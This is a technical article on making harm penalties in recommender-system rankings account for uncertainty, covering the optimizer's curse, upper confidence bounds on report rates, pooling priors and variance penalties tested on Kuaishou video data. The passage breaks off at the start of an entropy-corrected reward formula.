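# Harm penalties that account for uncertainty: pessimistic estimates, ensemble disagreement and abstention

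## Harm terms in ranking scores and why their errors matter

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of posts, videos or products, the few that a user will see. It usually works in stages. A filter that needs little computation narrows the stock to a pool of candidates, a model predicts how the user would respond to each one, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score. The system then shows the items with the highest scores. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this last step top-k recommendation, where k is the number of places to fill, and describes it as the method of choice in many working systems.

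A ranking score that counts only clicks and watch time favours whatever draws them, including some material that users report, regret or come to harm from. A common remedy is to predict the harm and subtract it from the score. But the prediction is often wrong, and its errors carry over into the score.

### The base score

In its simplest form the score of an item i is

score(i) = ê(i) − λ · ĥ(i)

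The first part, ê(i), is the engagement term, such as the predicted chance of a click or the predicted minutes of viewing. The second, ĥ(i), is the harm term, such as the predicted chance that the user reports the item. The hats mark estimates of the true values e(i) and h(i), which nobody observes directly. The harm weight λ converts harm into units of engagement. If one video has a predicted click chance of 0.30 and a predicted report chance of 0.10, and another has 0.20 and 0.01, their scores at λ = 1 are 0.20 and 0.19, so the first ranks higher. Raising λ to 2 changes the scores to 0.10 and 0.18, which puts the second video first.

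Real ranking formulas have the same form but more terms. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights from code that Twitter once published: 11 for a good click, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. If a good click counts as 1, λ for reports is about 34. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* also notes the high weight on predicted negative feedback, and warns that platforms change such weights often. The code that X (formerly Twitter) released in January 2026 has a similar form. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, it predicts likes, replies and shares, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which get negative weights.

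A harm term can also have no effect on the ranking. Chee and colleagues maximise the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, in a model where the platform never shows harmful items and users find them elsewhere. If p is the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, and q is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful, the objective is p − λ(1 − p)q. This equals (1 + λq)p − λq, which rises with p whatever the value of λ. So if the user's tastes stay fixed, ranking by engagement alone is optimal and the penalty changes no recommendation. This result fails when recommendations shift tastes. On partly synthetic film data, policies that allowed for the shift did up to 77 percent better than the baselines.

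A harm term is useful only where it changes the order that the engagement term alone would have produced, so its value depends entirely on the harm estimates for individual items. Chee and colleagues assume that the platform knows exactly which items are harmful, but a real platform has to estimate this.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a harm model is unbiased, meaning that its errors for every item average out to zero, it tends to underestimate the harm of the items the system recommends. The errors would average out over many recommendations if the system showed items at random, but it shows the highest-ranked items, and an item is more likely to rank high when the model underestimates its harm.

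Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysis, where a consultant values several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for maximising a value, and it turns over easily for minimising a harm. Let i\* be the item with the lowest estimated harm and j the item with the lowest true harm. Then ĥ(i\*) ≤ ĥ(j), because i\* has the lowest estimate, and h(i\*) ≥ h(j), because j has the lowest true value. Subtracting,

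ĥ(i\*) − h(i\*) ≤ ĥ(j) − h(j)

The right-hand side averages zero because the choice of j does not depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, the error on the item actually chosen, therefore averages zero or less. For minimisation problems in general, *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) similarly concludes that a low estimated value does not guarantee a low value on new data.

In a simple case, 100 items all have a true harm of 0.20, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the expected lowest estimate is half that distance below the mean, at 0.20 − 2.51 × 0.05, or about 0.075. A system that ranks on harm alone will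 therefore pick an item with an estimated harm rate of about 7.5 percent on average, when the true rate is 20 percent, even though each estimate is unbiased. This gap grows quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly. The expected lowest estimate is 0.172 with 2 candidates, 0.123 with 10 and 0.088 with 50.

It doesn't matter which item the system picks from this pool, because all of them are equally harmful. It matters once the pool includes a safer item. Suppose we add an equally engaging item with a harm of 0.10, half that of the others, which the platform has shown so often that its estimate is almost exact. The system should show this item, but it will show a more harmful one if any of the 100 noisy estimates falls below 0.10, which is two standard deviations under the true value. The probability of that is about 90 percent.

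An obvious reaction to harm slipping through is to raise λ. In the simple pool this makes the underestimation worse. Suppose that the items are equally engaging as well as equally harmful, and that the errors in the two terms are independent, with standard deviations σₑ and σₕ. The harm of the top-scoring item is then too low, on average, by

m · λσₕ² / √(σₑ² + λ²σₕ²)

where m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are items (2.51 for 100). With both standard deviations at 0.05, the shortfall is 0.089 at λ = 1 and 0.119 at λ = 3, and it approaches 0.125 as λ grows. A heavier harm weight makes the selection lean harder on the harm estimates, and so on their errors.

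The optimizer's curse is worst when the options have equal true values, because when they differ, the choice depends less on estimation error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates had a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment was 0.85 when the true values were equal and 0.54 when they were one unit apart. The second figure comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave 0.22, which made the bias appear to shrink much faster as the true values separate. Errors common to all the options also weaken the curse, since a model that underrates every item's harm by the same amount gets every forecast wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged.

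Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior belief about how true values are spread and moves each estimate towards the middle of that spread, moving noisier estimates further. If true harms vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as that of the estimation error, an estimate of 0.075 moves halfway back, to about 0.14. If true harms do not vary at all, it moves the whole way, to 0.20. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that credits Smith and Winkler with the name, points to a similar article published a year after theirs that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. As Ben-Haim notes, the difficulty is where to get the probability distributions. With a good prior, the method is attractive. It aims at accuracy, so it raises low harm estimates and lowers high ones, whereas pessimistic methods raise them all.

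The curse also affects evaluation. A team that picks a ranking rule and tests it on the same records will tend to overestimate how good it is. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies this for rules that pick the k best units from a list, using an estimator that combines a model's predictions with a correction from observed outcomes. Keeping the chosen rule fixed and refitting only the model on held-out data does not solve the problem in the regimes examined, because luck inflated the selected units' observed outcomes and the correction carries that inflation into the estimate. The study is about value gained, but by the same reasoning a team that reuses its records would underestimate the harm of its new ranking.

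### Three faults, and what uncertainty can reveal

Random error from having too few observations is enough to cause the curse. If an event has a true probability of 0.20, an estimate from 64 independent views has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the example. With 6,400 views, the standard deviation falls to 0.005. Standard statistical methods measure this kind of error fairly well.

Gaps in the data are another source of error. A recommender learns from logs of what an earlier system showed and how users responded. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) traces the resulting bias to users choosing what to rate or open and to the earlier system choosing what to show them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, call the mismatch between the logs and the conditions of use a big issue for any system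 that learns from logs alone. If the old ranking kept a class of videos away from teenagers, the logs don't show how teenagers respond to those videos, so the new model extrapolates.

The label can also be wrong because it measures something other than harm. Chee and colleagues used IMDB's parental guidelines to identify harmful films. That is sensible for an experiment, but a warning about violence or strong language is weak evidence of whether a film left a given viewer worse off. User reports, which few viewers file, have the same weakness.

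Uncertainty estimates capture random error. They capture gaps in the data only if the method is built to report more uncertainty far from its training examples. Many models extrapolate with a small reported error, and several models trained on the same logs can agree on the same wrong prediction. Uncertainty estimates also don't detect wrong labels. When the label is the parental rating, more data reduces the reported uncertainty about that rating, even though the rating isn't the harm itself. Correcting this error requires a better label, not more caution based on uncertainty.

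Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains however much data of the same kind one gathers. An item with 2 reports in 10 views and an item with 200 in 1,000 both have an estimated harm of 0.20, and the aleatoric uncertainty about whether the next viewer will file a report is the same for both. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.13 for the first item and 0.013 for the second, and this difference is epistemic. The optimizer's curse arises from errors in the estimate, so a correction for it should depend on the epistemic part. Penalizing total variance would mostly lower items' scores for the ordinary unpredictability of people, which the harm probability already takes into account.

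### The sign of pessimism, and four remedies

Pessimism means acting on an estimate shifted in the unfavourable direction. For a reward that direction is down, for a harm it is up:

cautious reward = r̂ − κσ

cautious harm = ĥ + κσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and κ, the caution coefficient, is the number of standard deviations to shift by. The score subtracts harm, so raising the harm estimate lowers the score, and both adjustments move an uncertain item down the ranking. The signs are easy to get wrong. An engineer who takes the rule "use the lower bound" from the literature on reward and applies it to the harm term makes the score optimistic, and it then promotes the items whose harm is least certain. One can instead put a single margin on the whole score, which lowers it by less. If the errors in ê and in λĥ are independent, each with standard deviation 0.05, two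 separate margins subtract 0.10κ and a joint one subtracts about 0.07κ.

The most direct of the four remedies replaces the harm estimate ĥ with an upper confidence bound, ĥ + κσ. A variance or disagreement penalty lowers the score by some measure of spread, often ensemble disagreement, which is how much the predictions of several models trained for the same task differ. A conservative objective acts earlier, during training. Its loss makes the model rate actions that are poorly represented in the logged data as worse than a plain fit would. This approach comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from past records without new trials. Abstention means the system declines to decide on an uncertain item and withholds it, replaces it or refers it to a person.

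All of these methods reduce engagement and coverage. Coverage has two meanings here. Catalogue coverage is the share of available items, or of their categories, that the system ever shows. Decision coverage is the share of items that the system decides on without abstaining. A pessimistic ranking can have a decision coverage of 100 percent and still place every new upload too low to be seen, because new uploads have the least data. Items that nobody sees generate no data, so they stay uncertain. A moderation system that sends a tenth of its items to human reviewers has a decision coverage of 90 percent, but its catalogue coverage may not fall at all if the reviewers approve most of those items.

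Much of the experimental work on these methods concerns reward, and in the notation of Chen and colleagues' survey, the reward function stands for users' clicks. In theory, the methods transfer easily to harm, because if harm is treated as negative reward, a lower bound on reward is an upper bound on harm. In practice, reports are much rarer than clicks, which makes the uncertainty on harm both larger and harder to measure. Estimating a click rate of 5 percent with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 views, while estimating a report rate of 0.1 percent with the same relative precision takes about 100,000. Reports are also only a loose proxy for harm, whereas clicks are close to what the engagement term is meant to predict. An experiment in which pessimism raised the number of clicks is therefore good evidence that pessimism counters the optimizer's curse, but weak evidence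 about how much harm it would prevent.

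## Upper confidence bounds on harm, derived from pessimistic click models

Upper confidence bounds on harm draw on research about clicks, where the margin for uncertainty is subtracted from the estimate instead of added. In *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (2022), Jeunen and Goethals rank items by a lower bound on the predicted chance of a click, extending their earlier *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* (2021). Their simulated users never report or regret anything, so the harm version has to be derived from their method, and their experiments don't test it.

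### A lower bound on clicks

Each record in the log holds a user's context, the item the system showed, and whether the user clicked. A vector x describes the user and the item together. Ridge regression predicts the click as a weighted sum of the entries of x, and picks the weights θ that minimise

‖y − Xθ‖² + γ‖θ‖²

where X stacks the vectors of all the records, y lists the clicks and γ sets how strongly the fit pulls the weights towards zero. This is the same as starting from a normal prior on the weights, centred on zero, and updating it on the log. The fit therefore yields a whole posterior distribution for each prediction, with a mean and variance in closed form:

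r̂(x) = xᵀΛ⁻¹Xᵀy

σ²(x) = s² · xᵀΛ⁻¹x, with Λ = XᵀX + γI

Here s² is the variance of a single outcome around its mean and I is the identity matrix. The variance σ² is small when the log contains many records that resemble x. The system then ranks items by r̂ − κσ instead of r̂.

When each item has a single feature of its own, the formulas simplify: an item with c clicks in n views has mean c/(n + γ) and variance s²/(n + γ). With γ = 10 and s = 0.3, which is about right for click rates near 10 percent, an item with 2 clicks in 10 views gets an estimate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.067. An item with 90 clicks in 990 views gets 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.009. The first item ranks higher on the plain estimate, but the second ranks higher at κ = 1, where the lower bounds are 0.03 and 0.08.

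Jeunen and Goethals tested this in RecoGym, a simulator of a shop whose users browse products on their own and sometimes click on recommendations. The older system that produced the log recommended products in proportion to how often the user had already viewed them, so a product the user had never viewed could not appear. To vary this bias, they made a different share of the older system's recommendations random in each log: none, one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 100, or all. The catalogues ranged from 10 to 250 products. In the tests of forecast error, each log covered 10,000 users and about 800,000 recommendations, and each ranking rule was then tested on another 10,000 users in a simulated live test. They ran every experiment five times.

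The main baseline was the plain ridge estimate with no margin. The comparison also included an unpenalised fit, the older system itself, and an unattainable ideal that used the true click probabilities. It left out methods that reweight the log by how likely the older system was to show each item.

With 250 products and no random recommendations, ranking by the plain ridge estimate gave a click rate of 1.6 percent. The predicted rate for the chosen items was about 6.8 percent, which was 5.2 percentage points too high. The article calls this overestimation by a factor of 3.25, which is the error divided by the true rate. Ranking by the lower bound removed the forecast error and raised the click rate by 28 percent, to about 2 percent. The ridge models had, if anything, slightly underpredicted clicks on the training data, so the overestimation came from picking the items with the highest estimates,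 as expected from the optimizer's curse.

When the older system had always recommended at random, the lower bound made no significant difference to clicks. Every product then had roughly the same amount of data, so the margins were about the same and the order did not change. The gains were largest with little randomisation, small logs and large catalogues. Most real platforms have these conditions, although 250 products is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that a general catalogue may hold. Jeunen and Goethals also limit the result to uses like filling the tiles on a homepage.

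### Choosing the width

Jeunen and Goethals chose the ridge penalty in the usual way, by minimising squared error on a held-out fifth of the log. That doesn't work for the margin, because squared error is lowest at the best central estimate, so minimising it would set the margin to zero. They tried ten margin widths, from 0, which leaves the estimate unchanged, to 0.45, and scored each one in the simulated live tests. If the width parameter measures the share of the posterior between the estimate and the bound, the widest setting corresponds to κ of about 1.64.

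The width that earned the most clicks also brought the average forecast error closer to zero. This suggests tuning κ for harm on a live platform by widening the margin until the harm predicted for the items shown matches the harm observed. But a wide enough margin will always bring the forecast error to zero and then past it, even if the ranking doesn't improve. A match therefore makes a value of κ worth testing, but a live test still has to confirm it.

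In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) studied how to learn rules for choosing patients' treatments from past records. In a small simulated example with two treatments, they multiplied a ridge margin of the form above by constants from 0 to 10 and found the results highly sensitive to the constant. If the constant is too small, the margin fails to cover the error where data are thin, and if it is too large, the margin penalises treatments that the data cover well. Their alternative draws many sets of weights from the posterior, discards those outside a 90 or 95 percent credible region, and uses the lowest prediction among the rest. For harm, one would use the highest. The method also works with neural networks, which the ridge formulas do not cover. Someone must still choose the confidence level, and the conventional 95 percent may be too cautious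 for ranking.

### From single items to ranked lists

A feed shows several items at once, and 100 items can fill four places in about 94 million ways, too many to estimate one by one. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, avoid this by using click models, which calculate a list's value from the appeal of each item in it. Just 100 lower bounds, one per item, then give a lower bound for every list.

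In the position-based model, a user looks at position k with probability pₖ and clicks if the item there appeals, which happens with probability θₖ, so the expected number of clicks is the sum of pₖθₖ. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top and stops at the first click, so the chance of a click is 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)⋯(1 − θ_K). In the dependent-click model, the user may continue after a click. In all three models, the list's value rises with each θₖ, so replacing every θₖ with a lower bound gives a lower bound on the list's value.

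The guarantee has a short proof. Let V be a list's true value, L its lower bound and c its margin, so that L is the estimate minus c and the estimate is within c of the truth. Let A\* be the best list and Â the one with the highest lower bound. Then

V(A\*) − V(Â) ≤ V(A\*) − L(Â) ≤ V(A\*) − L(A\*) ≤ 2c(A\*)

The first step holds because L(Â) is below V(Â), the second because no list has a higher lower bound than Â, and the third because L(A\*) is at most two margins below V(A\*). The loss therefore depends only on how well the log covers the best list, so poor coverage of bad lists does not increase it. For 1,000 items and four places, Cief and colleagues' bounds are about 16 times tighter when the older system already favoured the best items than when it chose at random.

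This condition is harder to meet for harm. The best list under a combined score contains items that are both safe and engaging, and a system built only for engagement may rarely have shown them. That system's log covers the most clickable items well, including the harmful ones.

Most of the experiments used search logs from Yandex, the Russian search engine. Cief and colleagues fitted a click model to the logs, generated new clicks from it, and compared each method's lists with the best list under that model, repeating each experiment 500 times. On the ten most frequent queries, lower bounds beat plain estimates for almost any width, in all three click models. They also chose the width on the first five days of data and tested it on the remaining 23, to mimic real tuning. The best setting put the bound at the tenth percentile of the posterior, which for a normal distribution is a κ of about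 1.28. The gain was largest with 100,000 logged lists per query, because with far fewer nearly every estimate was uncertain, and with far more hardly any were.

The researchers also deliberately fitted the wrong click model. When clicks followed the position-based model but the method assumed the dependent-click one, the Bayesian lower bound still had half the error of the plain estimate, although simpler methods that matched the data did better than both. Three further search datasets record relevance grades instead of clicks, so the researchers assigned the grades click probabilities of 5 to 80 percent. Report rates lie far below that range, so these experiments did not test the method at such rates.

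The position-based model applies directly to harm. The expected number of reports from a list is the sum of pₖhₖ, so replacing each hₖ with an upper bound gives an upper bound on the total. In the cascade model, a user reaches the fourth item only after passing over the first three, so the expected harm from the fourth falls as the appeal of the first three rises. A cautious estimate must therefore combine upper bounds on each item's harm with lower bounds on the appeal of the items above it.

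### Turning the sign

With an upper confidence bound in place of the harm estimate, the score becomes

score(i) = ê(i) − λ · (ĥ(i) + κσₕ(i))

where σₕ(i) is the standard deviation of the harm estimate. The name can mislead readers who know bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options while in use. There an upper confidence bound applies to reward and is optimistic, because trying an uncertain option yields data about it. Here it applies to harm and is pessimistic.

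Suppose λ = 1 and two items compete for one place. Item A has predicted engagement of 0.60 and predicted harm of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Item B has engagement of 0.66 and the same predicted harm, but a standard deviation of 0.06. Their scores are

A: 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.01κ = 0.55 − 0.01κ

B: 0.66 − 0.05 − 0.06κ = 0.61 − 0.06κ

With no margin, B scores 0.06 higher than A. At κ = 1 it still leads, by 0.55 to 0.54. The scores are equal at κ = 1.2, and above that A scores higher. Doubling λ halves this threshold to 0.6, since λ multiplies the margin as well as the estimate. A team that retunes λ without changing κ also changes how much it penalises uncertainty.

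Choosing A gives up 0.06 of engagement for an item whose predicted harm is no lower, so if both estimates are right on average, the choice prevents no harm on average. Two reasons could still justify it. B may have reached the final pair because the model underestimated its harm, in which case 0.05 is too low for B and about right for A. Or the platform may give bad outcomes more weight than an average does. If the errors are normal, the chance that B's true harm exceeds 0.10 is about 20 percent, while for A it is negligible. Jeunen and Goethals' results support the first reason by analogy. The second is a value judgement, and experiments on clicks are not evidence for or against it.

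The same normal distribution gives B a 20 percent chance of a negative harm rate, which is impossible. A mean and a standard deviation describe the uncertainty badly for rates this close to zero, and the problem gets worse as harm gets rarer.

### When harm is rare

Most items on a large platform have few views and no reports. The usual standard deviation of a rate ĥ from n views is √(ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n), which is zero when ĥ is zero. An upper bound built from it is then also zero for any κ, so an item with five views and no reports would count as perfectly safe.

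The binomial distribution gives a sound upper bound on the report rate of an item that has had no reports. If the item's true report rate is h, the chance of no reports in n independent views is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An item with 300 views and no reports could still have a report rate of 1 percent. Bounding the rate at 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 views with no reports.

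Cief and colleagues offer two kinds of lower bound on click rates, and both can be turned into upper bounds on report rates. The Bayesian bound starts from a beta distribution, a standard prior for rates, and updates it on the observed counts. With a flat prior, the upper bound after n views without a report is almost exactly 3/n, or 0.1 percent after 3,000 views. The other bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality and assumes only that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. It gives 2.2 percent after the same 3,000 views and would need about 1.5 million to reach 0.1 percent, because its width doesn't shrink to reflect the low variance of rare events. Either bound may work for clicks, but the Hoeffding bound is too wide to be useful for reports at any realistic number of views.

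Even 3,000 views is an optimistic figure, because it applies to one item chosen in advance. If 1,000 items each have a true rate of exactly 0.1 percent, about 50 of them will collect no reports in 3,000 views, and a ranking that favors clean records will promote those 50. A bound that holds for all 1,000 items at once, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 9,900 views per item without a report. Good items can also fail the test. An item with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 views without a report, and a single report raises the requirement to about 4,700 views. The calculation also assumes that views are independent, which is false if all 3,000 come from a creator's most devoted followers.

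### Pooling similar items

Few items will ever collect 3,000 views, so a usable bound has to draw on data from other items. One way is to learn the prior from the catalogue. Cief and colleagues do this with empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior that makes the observed counts across all items most probable. In their click experiments, this improved on the flat prior. They searched over beta distributions with both parameters between 1 and 512, so the lowest possible prior mean was 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. For report rates of 0.1 percent or less, the search would need a wider range.

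Suppose the report rates of a creator's earlier videos average 0.05 percent and vary between videos according to a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3,998. For a new video, this prior has the same weight as 2 reports in 4,000 views. The 95 percent upper bound on the new video's report rate is 0.12 percent before anyone watches it. The bound falls to 0.1 percent after about 740 views with no reports, compared with 3,000 without the prior.

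The saving assumes that the new video comes from the same population as the old ones. A creator with a hundred harmless cooking videos may upload a dangerous stunt, and the prior will keep its estimated harm rate too low until reports arrive. Treating all the videos as identical is even riskier. If 100 videos have 1,000 views each and no reports, the rule gives a bound of 3/100,000, or 0.003 percent. But that bound applies only to their average rate, so one video could have a rate of 0.3 percent if the other 99 had none.

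Hierarchical models make the pooling more principled by estimating how much related groups differ as well as what they share. *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2022) uses one to compute lower bounds on reward for many related tasks, and proves that the error bound shrinks as the prior becomes more informative. For harm, the groups could be creators or topics. If videos within a group vary widely, the model learns a broad prior and the bound on a new video stays appropriately wide.

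Ridge regression also pools data across items that share features. A new video about knife tricks gets a narrow margin if the log holds many similar videos, even from other creators. This assumes that the features capture what makes an item harmful and that harm is a weighted sum of them. If either assumption fails, the margin can be too narrow to cover the true harm.

A ridge model built for clicks also pulls every estimate towards zero by default. This is pessimistic for clicks, because an unfamiliar item gets a low predicted reward, but optimistic for harm, because the same item gets a low predicted harm. With one feature per item and γ = 100, an item with 2 reports in 100 views gets an estimated harm of 1 percent instead of 2 percent, and an item with no views gets zero. The margin must offset this shrinkage before it adds any caution. Centring the model on the catalogue's average report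 rate, or on the average for similar items, avoids the problem.

Labels from human reviewers are another source of information, but a costly one. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) fits a ridge regression to the labelled part of a dataset, then lowers the predictions so that, with high probability, none exceeds the true reward. A planning algorithm then uses the lowered predictions. A platform could fit a similar model to expert ratings of harm and raise its predictions, which would extend upper bounds from a reviewed sample to the rest of the catalogue. As with any ridge model, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the predicted quantity is linear in the features.

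### Margins on harm alone or on the whole score

A margin on harm can fail because it doesn't correct the engagement estimate, which selection also inflates. In Jeunen and Goethals' worst case, predicted click rates for the chosen items were too high by 0.052. At λ = 1, an error of that size cancels 0.052 of predicted harm, as much as the entire harm estimate of either A or B.

The alternative is one margin on the whole score, κ times the standard deviation of ê − λĥ. That standard deviation is

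√(σₑ² + λ²σₕ² − 2λρσₑσₕ)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the engagement estimate and ρ the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. With λ = 1 and both standard deviations at 0.05, it falls from about 0.07 for independent errors to 0.032 at a correlation of 0.8, and rises to 0.095 at −0.8. A margin on harm alone would use 0.05 in every case.

Errors in predicted engagement and predicted harm are positively correlated when the model misjudges how much attention an item attracts. A sensational video that draws more viewers than predicted may also draw more reports, and the two errors partly cancel in the score. The correlation is negative when the model mistakes clickbait for quality and so overestimates engagement while underestimating harm. Both errors then push the item up the ranking, so a system that picks the highest scores will tend to pick such items. A single margin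 on the whole score accounts for this, but only if the platform estimates the correlation, which two separately trained models do not provide.

A whole-score margin can also weaken the caution about harm. Suppose the engagement estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 for A and 0.01 for B, with independent errors. The whole-score standard deviations are then about 0.051 for A and 0.061 for B. Because these are so close, A ranks above B only when κ exceeds 6, compared with 1.2 when the margin applies to harm alone. At any ordinary setting, the uncertainty about A's clicks therefore leads the system to show B, the item with the less certain harm estimate.

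Whether that is a mistake depends on what λ means. If the platform would accept more harm in exchange for enough extra engagement, only the combined score matters, and a single margin on it is right. If harm matters separately, as when a law or a policy caps it, the harm estimate needs its own margin, because uncertainty about clicks doesn't affect whether an item is safe. The same distinction applies to guarantees about whole rankings. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, derives a training objective whose solution is guaranteed to do no worse than the system that produced the log, even with sparse feedback. If the guarantee covered only a combined score, it would still allow harm to increase as long as engagement rose enough to offset it.

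A platform can also use two margins with separate coefficients, lowering the engagement estimate and raising the harm estimate. This corrects for inflated clicks without letting click uncertainty reduce the penalty on a risky item. It also penalises new items twice, since they have little data of either kind, and it leaves two coefficients to tune. In the click experiments, the tenth-percentile bound worked best on the Yandex data, which suggests an engagement coefficient somewhat above 1. The experiments don't provide a similar guide for the harm coefficient, which depends on how rare reports are and how much worse it is to underestimate harm than to overestimate it.

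## Variance penalties tested on Kuaishou video data

A margin on each item's estimate corrects one ranking at a time, but a video feed makes a series of choices, each of which changes what the user has seen before the next. Offline reinforcement learning handles such a series by learning a policy, a rule that picks the next recommendation from the user's recent history. One approach builds a simulator from the logs and trains the policy in it. This takes few resources, but the policy learns to favor whatever the simulator overrates. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed this problem in robot control by penalizing the policy for the simulator's uncertainty. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, tested the same penalty on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Their tests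 used watch time and clicks as rewards, so the findings apply to harm only by analogy.

### A simulator that charges for uncertainty

For a video feed, MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) starts by training a user model on the logs to predict the reward r̂(s, a) of showing video a to a user in state s. The state summarises the last few videos and the user's responses to them. For the user model, Gao and colleagues trained an ensemble of several copies of DeepFM, a neural network for predicting clicks and ratings, and used their average prediction as r̂.

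The next step lowers each predicted reward by a multiple of its uncertainty u:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − κ · u(s, a)

In both papers, λ weights uncertainty, not harm. It corresponds to the caution coefficient κ, but Gao and colleagues multiply it by a variance instead of a standard deviation.

The policy then trains on simulated sessions. It recommends a video, the user model returns the lowered reward, the state changes, and the policy recommends again. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the session. Without the penalty, this is an older method called MBPO, so comparing MBPO with MOPO isolates the effect of the penalty.

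According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a related method called MOReL ends the simulated run when the ensemble's members disagree strongly. Yu and colleagues argue for a gradual penalty instead, because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

### The performance bound

Let η(π) be the total reward that policy π would earn from real users, with each later round discounted by a factor γ. Let ε(π) be the uncertainty u that π runs into in the simulator, summed and discounted in the same way. The policy π̂ that MOPO finds then satisfies, for every policy π,

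η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2κε(π)

The proof is the same as for ranked lists, with κε(π) as the margin, and it holds if the simulated total for every policy is within κε(π) of the real one. If π is the system that produced the log, ε(π) should be small because the simulator learned from its data, so MOPO should do about as well as that system or better. If π is the best possible policy, how far MOPO falls short of it depends on how uncertain the simulator is along that policy's path.

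The bound assumes that the uncertainty u is at least as large as the simulator's error for every state and action, and that κ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.9, the general formula gives κ = γ/(1 − γ) = 9. A log isn't enough to confirm the first assumption, since the largest errors may lie where it has no data. Yu and colleagues concede that their practical estimate of u "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat κ as a number to tune. The bound is therefore a reason to expect the penalty to work, but not a guarantee for any policy trained this way.

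A recommender's next state follows mechanically from the video it showed and the user's response, so all the uncertainty is about the response. This makes recommendation simpler in one respect than robotics, where a simulator must predict where the robot ends up.

### Two simulated video feeds

Testing a policy without live users requires knowing how a user would respond to any video it might pick. In KuaiRec, 1,411 users each watched all or nearly all of the same 3,327 videos, so the test can look up the reward (viewing time divided by the video's length) for almost any pick. The policy trains on a separate, ordinary log of 7,176 users and 12.5 million interactions.

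KuaiRand is sparser, with about 1.19 million randomly chosen recommendations inserted into the normal feeds of 27,285 users. The reward is a click. These recommendations cover under 0.6 percent of possible user-video pairs. According to *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the same tests, a DeepFM model fills in the rest. The "real users" of KuaiRand are therefore mostly predictions from the same kind of network that the policy trained on, and the test can't detect an error if both networks share it.

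Gao and colleagues added a quit rule to both simulators. A session ends when a category repeats within a window of four rounds, or after 30 rounds at the latest. No video appears twice in a session.

They measured the total reward per session and split it into reward per round and session length. A fourth measure, majority category domination, is the share of recommendations that come from the most popular categories, which together cover 80 percent of the training items (12 of 31 categories in KuaiRec and 13 of 46 in KuaiRand). A high share means low catalogue coverage. They trained each policy for 200 epochs and tested it on 100 sessions after each epoch. The published figures are averages over all 200 epochs, so they include results from partly trained policies and favour methods that learn quickly.

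### Better videos, shorter sessions

On KuaiRec, adding the penalty raised the reward per round by 16 percent, from 0.770 to 0.892. It also shortened the average session from 15.6 rounds to 12.8 and raised the share of dominant categories from 0.362 to 0.479. The total reward fell from 12.0 to 11.4, well within the reported spreads of 1.3 and 1.8. When Gao and colleagues increased κ, the reward per round and the share of dominant categories rose together.

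They call the second change a Matthew effect, in which popular items gain at the expense of rare ones. The old system seldom showed videos from small categories, so the user model's predictions for those videos are uncertain, and the penalty lowers their estimated rewards. The policy then stays with the popular categories, where the user model's predictions are good, and soon recommends the same category repeatedly.

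On KuaiRand the penalty did very little. Total reward was 10.93 both with and without it. With the penalty, reward per round rose from 0.431 to 0.437, session length fell from 25.3 to 25.0, and the share of dominant categories rose from 0.306 to 0.343. These changes were in the same direction as on KuaiRec, but the gain in accuracy was close to zero.

### The entropy correction

Gao and colleagues' own method, DORL (debiased model-based offline reinforcement learning), keeps the penalty and adds a term for variety:

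r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − κ · u(s, a) + β · H(s)

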